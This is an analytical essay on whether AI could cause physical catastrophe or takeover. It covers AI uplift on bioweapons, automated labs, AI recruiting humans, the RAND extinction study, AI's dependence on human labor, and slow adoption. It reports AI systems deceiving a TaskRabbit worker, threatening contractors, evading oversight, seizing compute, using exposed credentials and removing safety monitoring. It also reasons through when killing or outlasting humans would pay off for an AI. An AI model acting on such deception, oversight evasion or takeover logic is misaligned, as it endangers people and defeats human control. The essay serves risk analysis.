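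Olvera's example of what can go wrong is Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese doomsday cult with an estimated $1 billion and a team that included doctors, engineers and microbiologists. It sprayed what it believed was a deadly germ from a rooftop and harmed nobody. Several steps had failed, and the cult's specialists didn't have the experience to notice. One reader, who has worked with DNA, replied that Olvera exaggerates the difficulty of such work and that the cult was unusually incompetent. Aum Shinrikyo later killed more than a dozen people in the Tokyo subway with a different kind of weapon, but even with its money, it never came close to causing a physical catastrophe.

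More recent assessments are less reassuring than the trial. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, released in September, concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. The company judges, with some uncertainty, that the model can't replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published three weeks later, treats that model the same way and says its weaknesses limit how far it can replace scarce human expertise. These judgments don't contradict Hong and colleagues, because "meaningful help" is a lower bar than a measurable rise in completed projects, and the models are more than a year newer. But skeptics can no longer use the 2025 result to describe current models.

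After seeing the result, the forecasters in Parry and colleagues' survey expected only slow improvement. Their median forecast was that 7% of people with AI would complete the core tasks if someone repeated the trial in 2026, and 11% in 2030. Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress on written tests, but in this case they overestimated it.

### Robots and automated laboratories

If robots could do any job that people do with their hands, an AI wouldn't need to recruit people. The International Federation of Robotics counted about 4.7 million industrial robots at work in 2024. But most factory robots repeat set movements in places that people have arranged around them, and people have to install, supply and repair them. The number of robots is therefore a poor measure of how much varied work they could do without supervision.

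Laboratories are a better test because experiments change all the time. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* describes one of the most ambitious attempts. GPT-5 designed experiments to make a protein more cheaply, and a robotic laboratory in Boston ran them and returned the measurements. Over six rounds, the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures and cut the protein's cost by 40% from the previous best. A program checked each design before the robots started, and people prepared, loaded and unloaded the materials.

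People also did much of the thinking. Buntz (2026), in *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*, reports that the human team chose the problem, set the limits of the search and decided which parts to leave to GPT-5. The biggest improvement came in the third round, when the model got internet access and data analysis tools but the team also switched to better materials, so nobody can say how much of it was due to the AI. The six rounds took six months. GPT-5 could presumably have designed the experiments in a small fraction of that time, so most of it went to other work.

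A robotic laboratory can do this kind of work because it repeats the same task with different recipes. James Zou, a biomedical data scientist at Stanford whom Hall interviewed, says automated laboratories are still fairly limited, mostly to some chemistry experiments, and can be prohibitively expensive. Experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Olvera adds that experts have to recalibrate the machines for each new kind of work. In a spring 2026 survey of 300 industry leaders, reported in R&D World's *For AI co-scientists to scale, scientists have to trust them*, 54% saw AI delivering value in regulatory paperwork and only 1% in hands-on laboratory work.

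Albergotti (2026), in *AI teaches a bitter biology lesson*, predicts that humanoid robots with dexterous hands will take over jobs such as handling mice and slicing tissue in the coming years. Even the most skeptical biosecurity experts Olvera interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots could eventually make expertise much easier to transfer. The skeptics' argument that lab work needs human hands is strong for now, but few people who have looked into it seem to think it will remain so.

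An AI can use a laboratory without owning one. R&D World reports that since March 2026, scientists have been able to describe an experiment to one company's AI agent in plain language and get an immediate price for having robots carry it out. An AI agent with a bank account could in principle place the same order. It could then get ordinary experiments done without a body, but the laboratory would see what it was making. Olvera argues that no legitimate automated laboratory would perform the most dangerous steps. This assumes good regulation, which Olvera acknowledges isn't yet in place.

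### People as an AI's hands

Doomers argue that an AI could get humans to do physical work for it. Nintil's *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay from the days of GPT-3, argues that an AI could be dangerous even if it had no miraculous inventions and were no more persuasive than the best human con artist. Such an AI would start by hacking, bribing and impersonating people over the internet, and would eventually have to give orders to humans and perhaps build robots. The essay accepts that this depends on the AI's surroundings. An AI transported to seventeenth-century London could do very little, but it can pass for a person in a society where people deal with each other through screens.

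People already do physical work planned by an AI. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* notes early examples in which AI drives the design of experiments and humans carry them out. These examples show that the arrangement is practical. But the people involved know what they are working on and why, so the examples don't show that an AI could get people to help with something harmful.

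The best-known case of deception comes from safety testing before GPT-4's release in 2023. The model asked a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do odd jobs, for help with a test that websites use to keep out bots. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 said it had a vision impairment, and the worker helped. The researchers had given the model a lot of assistance, and the job was harmless and took moments, but a model from 2023 could already think of a lie that worked.

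In 2025, Anthropic described an experiment in which Claude ran a small shop in the company's office and lost money. Claude could ask workers from a partner firm, Andon Labs, to restock the shelves, and they did. It also imagined a conversation about restocking with an Andon Labs employee who didn't exist, and threatened to find another firm when a real employee corrected it. Newer models would probably manage better, but in this case the workers Claude relied on for restocking noticed that it was confused.

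Agents will also pressure people without being told to. In the UK AI Security Institute's test, one did this using online identities it had invented, although its target refused.

Skeptics reply that recruits ask questions, make mistakes and talk, and all three are real problems for an AI. The TaskRabbit worker asked a question, and a job that takes months would give people many more chances to do so. Mistakes may be a bigger problem than suspicion. An AI that can't see the work has to rely on what people tell it, and in Hong and colleagues' trial, neither the beginners nor the models noticed many of the errors. A worker who doesn't know the true purpose of a job would also struggle to notice that it has gone wrong.

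Hiring more people doesn't solve this. It raises the chance that one of them will do the job well, but it also raises the chance that one will talk. If each of 20 recruits has a 95% chance of staying silent, the chance that they all do is only 36%:

0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

These numbers are invented, and recruits who see nothing suspicious are much more likely to stay silent. Businesses routinely divide up work so that few people understand the whole, and most people who deliver a parcel or assemble a part never ask what it is for. An AI could try the same, but it would then have to fit the pieces together without anyone on site who understood them.

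Some people might help an AI knowingly. The risk then depends on how much the AI can teach them, and they face the same physical obstacles whether they are using the AI or were recruited by it.

Other people might help an AI because they believe they are on the right side. Someone in the field told Talking Points Memo that disaster would probably come from a general conflict with language models, and possibly humans, on both sides, rather than from a single rogue model. In such a conflict, an AI wouldn't have to trick a stranger into building a weapon, because soldiers and factory workers would already be doing physical work for their own reasons. This is a serious reply to the skeptic, but the danger then depends on a great deal of human hostility as well as on what the AI can do.

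### Obstacles that stop a plan and obstacles that delay it

Skeptics often present physical work as something that would stop an AI, when some of it would only slow the AI down. The four needs differ in this respect:

| Need | How an AI might get around it | What is left | Effect on a plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Paid, deceived or willing people; robots for routine work | Recruits who ask questions and make mistakes | Mostly delay |
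| Materials and equipment | Orders, rented machines, stolen money | Owners who can refuse | Can stop it |
| Tacit knowledge | Better advice; experienced recruits | Practice, and judgment when something new goes wrong | Delay for basic skills; can stop harder work |
| Elapsed time | Many experiments at once; better choices between them | Growth, delivery, construction and repair | Delay |

A scarce material can stop a plan because waiting doesn't produce it. Lack of judgment can also stop a plan, as Aum Shinrikyo's rooftop attack shows, because people who can't tell why an attempt failed learn little from trying again. The other obstacles mainly delay a plan, but people have many more chances to discover what the model is doing or replace it if the plan takes a year rather than a day.

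Evidence about physical work could change skeptics' minds more than evidence on most other points. If an AI could get any physical job done cheaply and quietly, skeptics such as Pinker would lose one of their main reasons for calm, although Pinker would still deny that it would want to harm anyone. People who worry about AI catastrophe would also have to reconsider if no AI could get dangerous work done without experts who knew exactly what they were doing. Evidence about beginners in a laboratory matters less. Parry and colleagues asked forecasters about the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate was 0.3% before the trial's result and 0.2% after. It would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found that AI made beginners five times as likely to succeed. These figures include laboratory accidents and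 people misusing AI, so they don't measure the risk from misaligned AI, but they suggest that even a dramatic result would leave most of these forecasters thinking such an outbreak unlikely.

An AI can at least partly make up for having no hands by using people. It can't get around the need for materials in the same way, because the people it uses must still get them from somebody who has them. Skeptics therefore have a stronger argument when they say that a particular plan needs something scarce than when they say that software has no hands. But the argument about scarcity has to hold for every plan that could cause a physical catastrophe, including those that use only common materials, and Benthall is right that AI researchers aren't the people to say how many such plans there are.

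Some of these obstacles will also last longer than others. Better models already give less of the bad advice that held back the beginners in 2025, and better robots would reduce the need for recruits. Materials will stay scarce only if their owners keep control of them. The time required will shrink as AI gets better at choosing experiments, but some delay will remain however capable the models become, because they can't shorten an experiment that takes a month to produce a result.

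## Extinction, lesser catastrophe and AI's dependence on people

How much physical work an AI would have to do depends on the outcome. Killing everyone is harder than killing a large share of humanity, and taking lasting control might require few deaths or none. Coxon and Hubinger warned of extinction, so skeptics who argue only against extinction are answering a claim people have made, even if they leave the lesser outcomes open.

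Loss of control here means that AI systems hold power that people can't take back. People could go on living under AI rule, so loss of control isn't in itself a physical catastrophe, but they would survive only as long as the AI allowed it. Mass death can also happen without loss of control, for example if an AI kills many people in a failed attempt to seize power.

### How the outcome changes the estimate

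As in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, forecasters' probabilities depend heavily on which outcome they are forecasting. The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026) cites a study in which superforecasters and other experts gave a 2.1% chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity by the end of the century, and a 0.38% chance that it would cause extinction. These figures imply that such a catastrophe, if it happened, would have about an 18% chance of ending in extinction.

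A newer project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, gets its forecasts from AI systems. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, reports that they put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050, and the chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2050 at 8.5%. The project also forecasts much smaller disasters, down to a thousand deaths. Harford thinks people might learn something about the larger risks from these smaller disasters because they can observe them. That seems reasonable for a disaster that kills a million people but less convincing for extinction, which has extra requirements.

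According to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026), the 2026 International AI Safety Report concluded that today's systems aren't capable of causing a loss of control. To do so, they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown.

Greenblatt, one of the three investigators of the Hugging Face incident, has estimated what would happen to people if misaligned AIs did seize effectively all power. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* gives Greenblatt's guess that extinction would follow about 25% of the time, and that in the other 75% of cases about 35% of people would die on average:

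Expected share of people killed = 25% + (75% × 35%) ≈ 51%

Greenblatt attributes about 15 of the 25 percentage points of extinction risk to industrial expansion, in which AIs build so much that the Earth can no longer support people. He attributes about 5 points to the takeover itself and only 4 to AIs that want to kill people.

Greenblatt expects many people to survive because keeping them alive would take the AIs little time and few resources. It would probably delay their expansion by less than a month and use less than a billionth of the resources they would eventually have, so even a very weak preference for human survival could be enough. Greenblatt thinks there is about a 70% chance that AIs would have such a preference and that it would suffice. One reader who shared many of these intuitions put the chance that AIs would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. Greenblatt calls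 the topic very speculative, and nobody has data that could settle it.

Greenblatt also argues that a weaker AI would find it harder to take over without killing people, so it might kill a larger share of them. This is awkward for skeptics, because if AI turns out to be less powerful than doomers imagine, a takeover becomes less likely but an attempt could be deadlier.

### What RAND found

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND Corporation study by Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon published in May 2025, examines whether an AI could succeed in killing everyone. It sets aside whether an AI would try, and it doesn't count a collapse of civilization that left survivors. The researchers started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, too numerous and too widely dispersed. They then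 tried to disprove it. Vermeer's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* summarizes the study for Scientific American.

They took three threats that people often consider existential and worked out how an AI might exploit each of them:

- **Nuclear war** would probably not cause extinction, even if an AI could launch every warhead in the world. It would be cataclysmic, but some people would survive and might rebuild.
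- **Pathogens** were a plausible extinction threat. The main difficulty for an AI would be reaching communities that had isolated themselves. A disease that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species.
- **Altering the climate** could also make the Earth uninhabitable, but only through a deliberate industrial effort that escaped international monitoring. Speeding up ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough.

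The researchers concluded that an AI would need four things, and that without all of them it would fail:

1. It would have to adopt extinction as an objective.
2. It would have to control the physical systems that create the threat.
3. It would have to persuade people to help it, and hide what it was doing for long enough.
4. It would have to keep going without people, because killing the last survivors would take further work after society had begun to collapse.

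Vermeer calls each of the extinction scenarios "immensely challenging" and says none could happen by accident. But he thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps without meaning to. Hiltzik wrote in the Los Angeles Times that the researchers thought extinction threats probably should be ruled out. That goes further than Vermeer, who wrote that "it is not absurd to say" AI could one day kill us all.

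Vermeer's 2026 complaint that extinction forecasts resemble prophecies is consistent with this earlier work, which tried to identify what an AI would have to do to cause extinction but did not estimate how likely that was. The study is more useful to skeptics as a list of obstacles than as support for any particular low probability.

### Objections to the study

The Existential Risk Observatory replied that RAND had tested the wrong event. Conquerors don't usually kill everyone in the territory they want. In 1940 the Netherlands, with nine million inhabitants, surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people. An AI could likewise take control after killing a tiny fraction of humanity, or by manipulating people so that they didn't resist. Once in control, it wouldn't need to hurry, and the survivors RAND counted as evidence against extinction would be at its mercy.

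This is a good answer to the argument that people are too dispersed, since a dispersed population is safe only if nobody has the time and power to look for it. But it assumes that the AI has already taken control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had invaded their country and could occupy it, and an AI would need some equivalent of that army. The reply also assumes that control would last, because the AI would have to hurry if people could take it back after a few years.

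The Observatory also asked why a future AI would limit itself to three threats. RAND's hypothesis was that no scenario exists, and three examples could not prove that, particularly when two turned out to be plausible.

RAND's first requirement, that the AI adopt extinction as an objective, leaves out the outcome Greenblatt and many doomers expect, in which people die as a by-product of what the AI does. Vermeer's statement that extinction couldn't happen by accident applies to the scenarios his team studied. It doesn't cover an AI economy that grows until people can no longer live alongside it, although such an economy would need far more control over the physical world than any AI has today.

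Breakthrough Journal objects that extinction is the wrong standard. RAND set nuclear war aside because there aren't enough working warheads to kill everyone, even though hundreds of millions or perhaps billions of people could die. An AI-enabled nuclear war would be unthinkable even if some people survived. RAND said openly that it was considering only extinction, so this isn't a mistake in the study. But the study isn't evidence that AI couldn't cause a physical catastrophe, because on nuclear war it comes closer to supporting the opposite conclusion.

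Breakthrough Journal also finds the study inconsistent because RAND allowed for an AI that secretly takes over enough industrial capacity to heat the planet, but didn't consider that the same AI might make more warheads. RAND could answer that warhead materials are much scarcer and better guarded than the materials needed to heat the planet. But then the finding on nuclear war depends on the controls on warhead materials as well as on the size of today's stockpile, which makes the study's conclusion less general than it sounds.

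### What AI needs from people

A separate skeptical argument is based on RAND's fourth requirement, that the AI keep going without people. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, developed the argument in response to Yudkowsky's claim that losing a conflict with a powerful AI would be at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead in the same second. AI Impacts argues that if this happened in something like today's world, the AI would probably doom itself too, because people run the power plants, make the spare parts and build the chips.

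| What a data center needs | People who provide it |
|---|---|
| Electricity | Turbine operators on site; staff at power plants, on the grid and in fuel supply |
| Cooling | Heating and cooling technicians; mechanics |
| Monitoring and repairs | Facility engineers; control specialists; data center technicians |
| Protection | Security guards |
| Replacement chips | Miners, chip-plant engineers and machine makers in many countries |

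Few of these people work at the data center itself, where teams work around the clock. Fortune (2026) cites a US Chamber of Commerce figure of fewer than 200 local jobs at a typical data center. Quartz (2026) reports that Meta expects to keep about 500 permanent workers at its site in Louisiana and that Microsoft plans up to 600 at one in Indiana. The contract for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, requires at least 57 jobs, though one of the developers told Advisor Perspectives (2025) that it expected more than 100.

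The sites also depend on many people elsewhere. Abilene uses both its own natural gas generation and power from the grid, according to Epoch AI (2026), so people have to keep both supplies going. AI Impacts puts the lifetime of an AI chip at about five to seven years. Replacements come from one of the most complicated supply chains in the world, with only a few important companies at each step, and much of the necessary knowledge is in their engineers' heads.

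In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who has long covered robotics, agrees. Lee suggests that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left their machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants.

The premise is therefore true today. An AI that killed everyone this year would lose its electricity soon after, long before its chips wore out. But this dependence doesn't make an AI unable to kill everyone, and it could deter only an AI that understands it and cares about the consequences.

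### An AI that doesn't care or gets it wrong

An AI might not value its own survival. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face attack accepted permanent shutdown for the sake of an experiment. AI Impacts replies that an AI with no long-term goals also has less reason to kill everyone, because the usual motive proposed is to secure resources and power for later. This reply is fairly strong for an AI that acts on its own initiative, but much weaker if a person has told the AI to cause mass death, or if the deaths are a side effect of a goal that the AI can reach before the power fails.

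An AI that does have long-term goals could still decide to take the risk. Let r be the chance that it achieves its goal if it leaves people alone, and s the chance that it achieves it after killing them. It gains from killing them only if:

s > r

Today s is close to zero, because the AI would soon stop running without people. For an AI that expects people to keep it going indefinitely, r is much higher, so it should leave them alone. But an AI that expected its developers to retire it next month might put r at only 1%, in which case a 2% chance of managing without people would be enough to favor acting against them. These numbers are invented, but they show that dependence on people restrains an AI least when it has little to lose.

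The AI would also act on its own estimate of s, which could be wrong. AI Impacts points out that the AI would be gambling on untested skills, since it can't know it can run a chip plant until it has run one. AI Impacts takes this as a reason for the AI to hold back, but current agents often act on false beliefs, as the July agents did about the scorer. An AI that overestimated its skills would destroy itself, but only after killing people. It could also misjudge the size of the harm and start something that spread beyond the few people it expected to affect.

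### An AI that waits

A more careful AI could wait until machines had replaced people. In a January 2026 post, Cotra proposes tracking when AI becomes self-sufficient, meaning that AI systems and their physical infrastructure could keep copying themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. She argues that AIs would have to reach this point before killing the last person, or they would destroy themselves too. She thinks AI will more likely than not become self-sufficient within ten years, and might do so within five.

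Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years. His median is 50 years, and he gives a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Much of the disagreement is about robots. Cotra thinks they mainly lack good enough AI, while Lee thinks their hands, durability and repair costs are also far from adequate. He expects companies to find it cheaper to automate 95–99% of a job and hire a person to do the rest. Cotra and Lee also disagree about tacit knowledge. Cotra expects that companies will train AI on what chip-plant workers know, because that would be profitable, or else that AI will be able to work it out from textbooks and trial and error.

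AI Impacts thinks people would notice an AI testing whether it could make chips or maintain a power grid, since that is much easier to see than a hidden motive. People probably would notice, but they might welcome it, because Cotra expects AI companies and chip makers to race to automate their own operations. An AI might then never need to run a secret test, since its owners would test it openly and give it more of the work whenever it did well.

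An AI might not have to wait for complete self-sufficiency. A reader of the AI Impacts post complained that it overlooks partial solutions. One would be to rely on existing chips, which last several years. An AI that could keep the electricity on could use that time to learn how to make new ones, running fewer copies of itself in the meantime. But even a small AI population would need many kinds of parts and materials, and Lee argues that the people who supply them are spread around the world. Any material that had to come from a mine in Chile, for example, would still require someone working there.

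### An AI that keeps some people working

An AI could also keep only the people it needs alive. If it needed 50 million workers, in line with Cotra's guess of tens of millions, that would be about 0.6% of a world population of eight billion. If each worker needed nine other people to provide food, medicine and everything else, the total would be 500 million, or about 6%. AI's dependence on people therefore doesn't rule out the death of about 94% of humanity.

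An AI that killed almost everyone but still needed some people's work would struggle to keep those people alive, since few ways of killing on that scale would spare them. The survivors would then have to cooperate with the system that had killed almost everyone they knew. AI Impacts doubts that an AI could persuade or coerce everyone with the relevant skills, because they are scattered across many countries. Those people could also refuse to work or cut the power.

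These difficulties would shrink as automation reduced the number of people needed. Cotra imagines an AI directing unskilled workers who wear head cameras and earpieces. Lee accepts that this could be possible a decade or more before robots can do everything, but he thinks it would take tens of millions of people and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. Cotra thinks thousands might be enough, and says that a small number of coerced people or willing defectors would then become very important.

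If an AI needs people, its simplest option is to leave them alive and in their jobs. An essay in Live Science argues that a superintelligence would have no reason to get rid of humans, who already build its data centers, make its chips and expand its power supply. Cotra likewise finds it plausible that AIs could take over the world and keep control while still depending on people for important physical work, so the dependence argument doesn't reassure someone whose main fear is loss of control.

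### Whether these arguments are cruxes

| Skeptical argument | Against extinction | Against mass death | Against loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| People are too numerous and dispersed | Strong, unless an AI already in control has time to finish | Weak | Irrelevant |
| AI would lose the labor it runs on | Strong until machines replace people, if the AI cares and calculates well | Weaker, because an AI could spare the workers it needs | Irrelevant; it gives an AI a reason to keep people |
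| AI would care slightly about people | Uncertain | Weak against deaths during a takeover | Irrelevant |

Whether AI could kill everyone is central for skeptics such as Marcus, whose stated conclusion is about extinction. It matters much less to people who are worried about an AI takeover. Greenblatt writes that it probably shouldn't change anyone's actions much whether a takeover would cause extinction 10% or 90% of the time. For someone who gives takeover a 20% chance and accepts Greenblatt's other figures, the expected death toll is about 10% of humanity. Proof that some people would always survive would lower this only to about 7%, if 35% of people still died in the typical takeover. To reassure such a person, a skeptic has to argue that a takeover is less likely.

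Dependence on people is a stronger crux, but only for some scenarios. If AI could never do without human labor, doomers would have to give up the scenario in which a patient, calculating AI kills everyone at once to secure its future. They could still keep those in which it miscalculates, doesn't care about its future, or rules over people who work for it. A skeptic who relied only on this argument would have to reconsider on learning that AI could sustain itself.

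The two obstacles also differ in how long they will last. People will remain numerous and dispersed however good AI becomes. Dependence on human labor will weaken as companies automate, and an AI that can keep some people working doesn't have to wait until it needs no one. Lee would think self-sufficiency was closer if cheap, reliable humanoid robots spread quickly. Cotra would think it was further off if automation failed to take over more of the work of producing AI. She also wants someone to map that whole process and count each year how many people it still needs. She guesses tens of millions but says she doesn't know the real number.

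## Slow adoption and what it does not protect against

AI will depend on human labor as long as companies are slow to automate, so the last argument against extinction rests partly on how quickly people adopt AI. The best-known case for slow adoption is *AI as Normal Technology*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor of Princeton, which the Knight Institute at Columbia University published in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect people to keep control of AI, but mostly for other reasons.

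### Four stages between an advance and its effects

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a technical advance to its effects on society into four stages. The last two make up diffusion, the spread of a technology into everyday use by people and organizations. The measures in the table come from slides by Narayanan.

| Stage | What happens | What slows it down | How to measure it |
|---|---|---|---|
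| Invention | Researchers develop new methods, such as language models | Computing costs; researchers crowding around popular ideas | Benchmarks |
| Product development | Companies turn the methods into applications | Costly errors; know-how that nobody has written down | Studies of whether people work better with the product |
| Adoption | People and firms start using the product | Learning what it is good for and where it goes wrong | Surveys |
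| Adaptation | Organizations, laws and habits change to suit it | Reorganization and regulation | Economic statistics |

Self-driving cars show how slow product development can be. They improved through practice, much like AlphaZero, a program that learned to beat any human at chess within hours by playing against itself. But self-driving cars took more than two decades, because a mistake on the road can kill someone and developers could expand each round of testing only as far as safety allowed.

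For the later stages, the Knight Institute essay relies partly on a review of about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people, such as predicting whether a defendant will commit another crime. Most still used decades-old statistical methods. One reason for caution is that complicated models fail in ways that are hard to foresee. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, looked accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. Its predictions were based partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the illness.

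Electricity is their main historical example. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, economists could find little sign of electricity in the productivity statistics. Factories gained much from it only after owners rearranged the buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and managed workers.

The number of users can overstate how much people use AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5–3.5% of working hours, which raised labor productivity by an estimated 0.125–0.875%. These estimates imply that AI made people about 25% more productive during the hours they used it, so the total gain was small mainly because they used it so rarely.

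### What "normal" means

Narayanan and Kapoor also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean minor. The journalist Derek Thompson points out that past technologies have normally created financial bubbles and monopolies, and have destroyed some jobs while creating others. Narayanan and Kapoor write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but that it wouldn't have conveyed their disagreement with people who treat AI as an exception to history.

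Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects on society to be gradual even if the technology advances quickly. When some readers warmed to this view because OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed them in August 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor told them that they had probably misunderstood it. By the same reasoning, a breakthrough in mathematics doesn't refute their view.

### The clarification of May 2026

Thompson accepted their argument about jobs but not their optimism about safety. In spring 2026, American economic growth was about average, unemployment was below 5%, and employment and wages were rising even in jobs that had seemed easy to automate. He thought this was what a normal technology would look like, but he also thought AI's risks in hacking and biology were abnormal enough to justify extraordinary government action.

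In May, Kapoor and Narayanan replied in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that their arguments about jobs and misuse had always been separate. Their prediction about jobs depends on slow diffusion. Their case on misuse depends on the offense-defense balance (whether a given capability helps attackers or defenders more) and on resilience, society's ability to prevent, absorb and recover from harm without relying on the AI model itself being safe. They write that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". A criminal can start using a new program the day it comes out, even if a hospital may need years to approve it.

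A skeptic who claims that slow adoption protects against AI-assisted attacks therefore goes further than Kapoor and Narayanan do. Their optimism in May came largely from the history of computer security. Automated tools for finding software flaws have for years worked on a scale no person could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to the systems they were testing. The change was still painful, and in the early days of the internet 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping sites and search engines.

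By September, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) were less confident about hacking. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, they call it plausible that more capable agents will upset the balance, and they think the evidence is strong enough to justify urgent action.

### Whether a misaligned AI has to wait

Slow adoption did play some part in their original case on misaligned AI. They argued that an organization will not let an AI make important decisions until the AI has done well at less important ones. Suppose someone tells a robot to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. Careful adoption would filter out AI systems that take their goals too literally.

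Slow adoption protects only against systems that someone must adopt before they can do harm. Most of the agents that broke into Hugging Face ran on an unreleased research model, so no customer had to buy it or connect it to anything. In 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that AI's risks arise when people deploy it, not when they develop it. In their September essay, they admit that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking.

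These skeptics still don't think an AI that escapes control is inherently catastrophic. They regard hacking as unusual because an agent can do all of it without help, and they want separate defenses against each danger, including biological attacks and military AI. This distinction is reasonable because an escaped agent still has no body and no materials. But preventing mass death then depends on the physical obstacles and on whoever guards them.

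The filter can also let a bad system through. GPT-6 Astra was already OpenAI's main model when its helper agent removed safety monitoring in October. An AI might also behave well during testing because it is being tested. Narayanan and Kapoor consider such deception an engineering problem and expect better AI to make it easier to detect as well as to commit.

### How fast adoption has been

In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, disputes that adoption is slow. The group says Narayanan and Kapoor looked at the most cautious users, when the most aggressive ones will determine how fast AI is adopted. Hospitals had to buy sepsis tools, install them and train their staff, but a doctor can open a chatbot without asking anyone. The group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions and another in which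 the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

Narayanan and Kapoor answered that giving people access to a product isn't the same as diffusion. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* cites an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for routine jobs such as typing up dictated notes. About 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% the year before. The guide also reports that almost a year after "thinking" models came to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of its users used one on any given day. The 76% and 12% figures seem to describe different kinds of use, so both sides could cite doctors as evidence.

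The evidence from 2026 is just as uneven. Economic statistics in May showed no upheaval, and almost none of the industry leaders surveyed that spring saw AI delivering value in hands-on laboratory work. In software, by contrast, people use coding agents so heavily that OpenAI could scan tens of millions of interactions, and its own staff give agents a wide range of research tasks. Adoption has been fastest where the work is already done on a computer and needs no regulator's permission.

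National averages matter less for catastrophe than they do for jobs. Suppose 300 organizations each have a 1% chance of giving an agent dangerous access this year. Only three of them would do so on average, which would barely show up in a survey, but the chance that at least one does is about 95%:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

These numbers are invented. One careless organization usually can't cause a catastrophe, but a leading AI developer or an army could. The AI Futures Project says its scenario mainly requires adoption by AI companies, government and the military. AI companies face little regulation and already use their newest models in their own research. In one survey of government employees, 51% used AI daily or several times a week, and in 2025 the US Defense Department signed contracts worth $800 million with four AI companies. These figures show interest and spending, but are little evidence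 of how much the military lets AI decide. Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly excluded military AI from their 2025 analysis, so their argument is no reassurance about military use.

The two sides also disagree about whether the speed limits are permanent. The AI Futures Project argues that self-driving cars didn't inherently need two decades, since teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It thinks today's AI needs more examples than people do, and expects this to improve. One reader of the reply objected that people may learn such skills quickly because evolution has already given them most of the necessary brain circuits. Learning from fewer examples would also ease some limits more than others. An AI would need fewer road tests, but it would still have to wait for a law to change or for a hospital to retrain its staff.

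### What slow adoption can still limit

Slow adoption limits the power that people choose to give AI. A doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion still makes the decision, and regulators can keep AI out of power station controls for years. This protects against an AI that would misuse the power it is given, but not against one that takes power, as the July agents did when they used login credentials that people had left exposed. AI can also influence decisions through advice, without any formal authority. In 2025, several news outlets reported that the Trump administration might have used AI to set its tariffs, because the formula matched what four popular chatbots recommended. The government denied it.

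The most valuable protection from slow adoption is probably that it limits how many robots an AI could take over. This postpones the day when AI could run power plants and chip factories without people. Slow adoption doesn't protect computers in the same way, because they are already connected. *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* retells the story of the Morris worm, which a graduate student released in 1988 to measure the size of the early internet. A bug made it spread out of control, and within hours it had reached about 6,000 machines, roughly 10% of the network, although none of their owners had chosen to adopt it. Like the worm, an AI that breaks into computers would depend on the spread of the internet. The Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* quotes Stuart Russell saying that in July, OpenAI lost "a big chunk of their own compute infrastructure" to its agents.

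**Time.** Slow adoption gives people longer to prepare for a world that relies on AI. It gives them much less time to prepare for an attack, because that danger starts when a capable enough model exists. In their May essay, Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most. If a hospital needs a year to fix its weaknesses and gets a three-month head start, it is exposed for nine months:

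Time exposed = time needed to fix weaknesses − head start

The head start can disappear if the attacker is an unreleased model, because only its developer could have used it to look for weaknesses. Hugging Face had no chance to test its defenses with the model that broke in.

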